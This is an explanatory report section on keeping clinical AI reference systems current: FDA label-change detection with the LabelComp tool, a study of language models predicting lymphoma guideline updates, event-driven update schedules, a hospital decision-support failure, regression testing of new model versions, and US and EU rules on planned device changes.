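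### Tools that detect changes

Someone has to notice when a label or guideline changes. The FDA publishes a database of safety changes to US drug labels, partly so that companies can build the updates into clinical software. The database leaves out approved uses and doses, so an operator also has to check the full labels on another FDA site, Drugs@FDA.

Each new label then has to be compared with the old one. *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp* (Neyarapally, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that FDA researchers built for this purpose and released publicly. It extracts the text from both versions, splits it into sentences and highlights the differences. A language model trained on drug labels then marks any side effects in the changed text.

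FDA reviewers checked the results on 87 pairs of labels and found that the tool had missed only one of 483 side effects. The true number of misses may be slightly higher, because the reviewers could see the tool's output as they checked. By the strictest scoring, about a third of the terms it flagged were false alarms, meaning they were irrelevant, incomplete or already on the old label. For example, the tool can mistake the word "all" for the abbreviation for acute lymphocytic leukaemia. This is the right balance for safety work, because a pharmacist can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but can't act on a change the tool misses. The tool looks for new side effects in five sections of the label, so it would not replace a check for new doses or deleted warnings.

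Guidelines are harder because they have no common format or central register. One approach is to have a model search the literature and predict what the next edition will say. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, describes a test of this on a German lymphoma guideline. In August 2025, two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, read the 2021 edition and proposed updates. The official revision appeared two months later with 30 substantive changes, and the models had predicted 37% and 40% of them.

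The models' wrong predictions are as informative as their misses. The models presented drugs approved only in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany, and took promising early results as settled. They also expected a new regimen to replace older chemotherapy, which the human committee kept as an alternative. Newer models would probably do better, but any system that updates advice ahead of the official body risks giving users recommendations that nobody has approved.

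Models were much more useful for checking existing documents. In the same study, a pair of models reviewed 28 recently updated guidelines and found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, most of them harmless. They also found a few clinically relevant errors, such as an invalid scoring formula. An operator could run a similar check before loading a new guideline and send any suspected clinical error to the society that published it.

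### A schedule driven by events

Fixed schedules waste effort on topics that haven't changed and leave others out of date. Garner and colleagues explain that Cochrane dropped its two-year rule because it couldn't keep every review current, and now updates reviews by need and priority. An operator can do the same by setting a separate update deadline for each kind of event, counted from when the event happens.

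| Event | What staff do | Deadline | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, contraindication or safety withdrawal | Add it to the urgent list, then replace the label | Same day | Duty pharmacist |
| Any other label change, including a removed warning | Replace the label in the collection | One week | Pharmacist |
| New guideline edition or revised recommendation | Replace the document, archive the old one and write test questions | Two weeks | Clinician in that specialty |
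| New systematic review or retracted trial | Check which documents rely on it | Monthly | Medical librarian |
| New model version | Run the full regression test, then switch | Two months | Engineer and clinician together |

No published study compares schedules like this, so the deadlines are judgements. The workload looks manageable, since even a service covering 200 fairly new drugs would need to process only about three label changes in a typical week.

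Removed warnings need more care than the table suggests. Replacing the label might not stop a model from repeating a warning it learned in training, such as the one about suicidal thoughts on Wegovy. After such a change, staff should ask the model a few test questions and add an entry to the urgent list if it still gives the old warning.

Event alerts will miss some changes, so each topic also needs a routine check. Garner and colleagues recommend checking more often when a treatment is new and studies are arriving quickly. They also describe a US health agency that counts downloads and citations to help decide which reviews to update. An operator can use a better guide, the log of its own users' questions, and should check a document that supports 5,000 answers a month before one that supports three.

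Staff also have to remove outdated material. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical AI systems, counts a system as properly maintaining its knowledge only if it both adds new evidence and removes stale or retracted items. Many operators will find adding evidence much easier to organise, because new documents are announced, while old ones stay in the system until someone removes them.

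### What happens when nobody maintains the rules

A software failure at a Boston hospital shows why each job needs a named person. In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described a reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital that told doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a long time. The hospital's systems switched to a new internal code for the drug, but nobody updated the reminder to match, so it gradually stopped appearing for new patients. Staff took years to notice. In the team's survey, 93% of the hospital information chiefs who responded had seen at least one failure in their own decision-support software.

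The rule was still medically correct, but it failed because something it depended on had changed. The failure was hard to notice because patients who don't need a reminder don't get one either. An urgent list could fail in the same way if a company renames a drug or a new app version stops passing the user's medicines to the software. The simplest protection is to test every entry daily with an automatic question and alert a named pharmacist and a deputy if the expected text doesn't appear.

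### Testing each new version

A regression test checks whether a new version can still do what the old one could. Operators need to run one after every change to the model, the search, the instructions or the way the software splits documents. To control when the model changes, they should specify its exact version in their settings instead of accepting whichever version the developer currently offers.

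An updated model can score higher overall and still miss questions that the old version answered correctly. If the old version answers 460 of 500 questions correctly and the new one answers 465, the new version may have gained 25 correct answers and lost 20. A clinician should read all 20, because one of them might be a drug interaction that the old version always caught. Researchers who study repeated updates call these losses silent regressions.

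The failures of fine-tuned and edited models suggest what the test should contain, and the same content suits a new model from the developer:

- changed recommendations, in several wordings, including cases that combine two facts
- unchanged recommendations from the same fields
- open questions, with a check on the length of answers and on referrals to a doctor
- questions where the search returns an old and a new document together
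- every serious error that users or staff have reported before

Even a large test can miss rare cases where the new version does worse than the old one. Operators can reduce the remaining risk by running both versions on real questions for a week or two, showing users only the old version's answers, and comparing the results. They should also keep the old version available for as long as the developer allows, so they can switch back within minutes.

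A new model can be worth adopting even if it answers some questions worse than the old one. If a model with a later cutoff fixes 40 outdated answers and introduces three errors on unchanged advice, the operator can usually correct those three with the urgent list and switch. The decision is harder when the new errors are spread across many topics, since no short list would cover them.

### What regulators ask

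In the United States, a company that sells software as a medical device normally needs new FDA permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would make frequent updates impractical, so a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance under a "predetermined change control plan."

Under FDA guidance from December 2024, such a plan should describe the changes the developer intends to make, explain how the developer will build, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the product within its intended use. A developer could describe a yearly model replacement this way, with the regression test and its pass marks as the protocol. A change outside the plan, such as extending an adult tool to children, would need a new submission.

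Much clinical reference software falls outside these rules. A 2016 law excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Showing the source and its date helps meet that condition. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. However, developers of general chatbots usually avoid device rules by not marketing the chatbots for medical use.

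In the European Union, the independent body that certified a device must approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The EU's AI Act adds a rule similar to the American one. When a high-risk system learns after release, a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the developer set it out in advance and the original assessment covered it. The act's requirements for medical devices have not yet taken effect.

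None of these rules limits how old a model's medical knowledge can be. They govern what a developer must do when it changes a product, so a developer that changes nothing has much less to file. An operator who wants current advice should therefore require it in the purchase contract, with a deadline for incorporating urgent label changes, notice before any change of model, and the right to see the results of each regression test.
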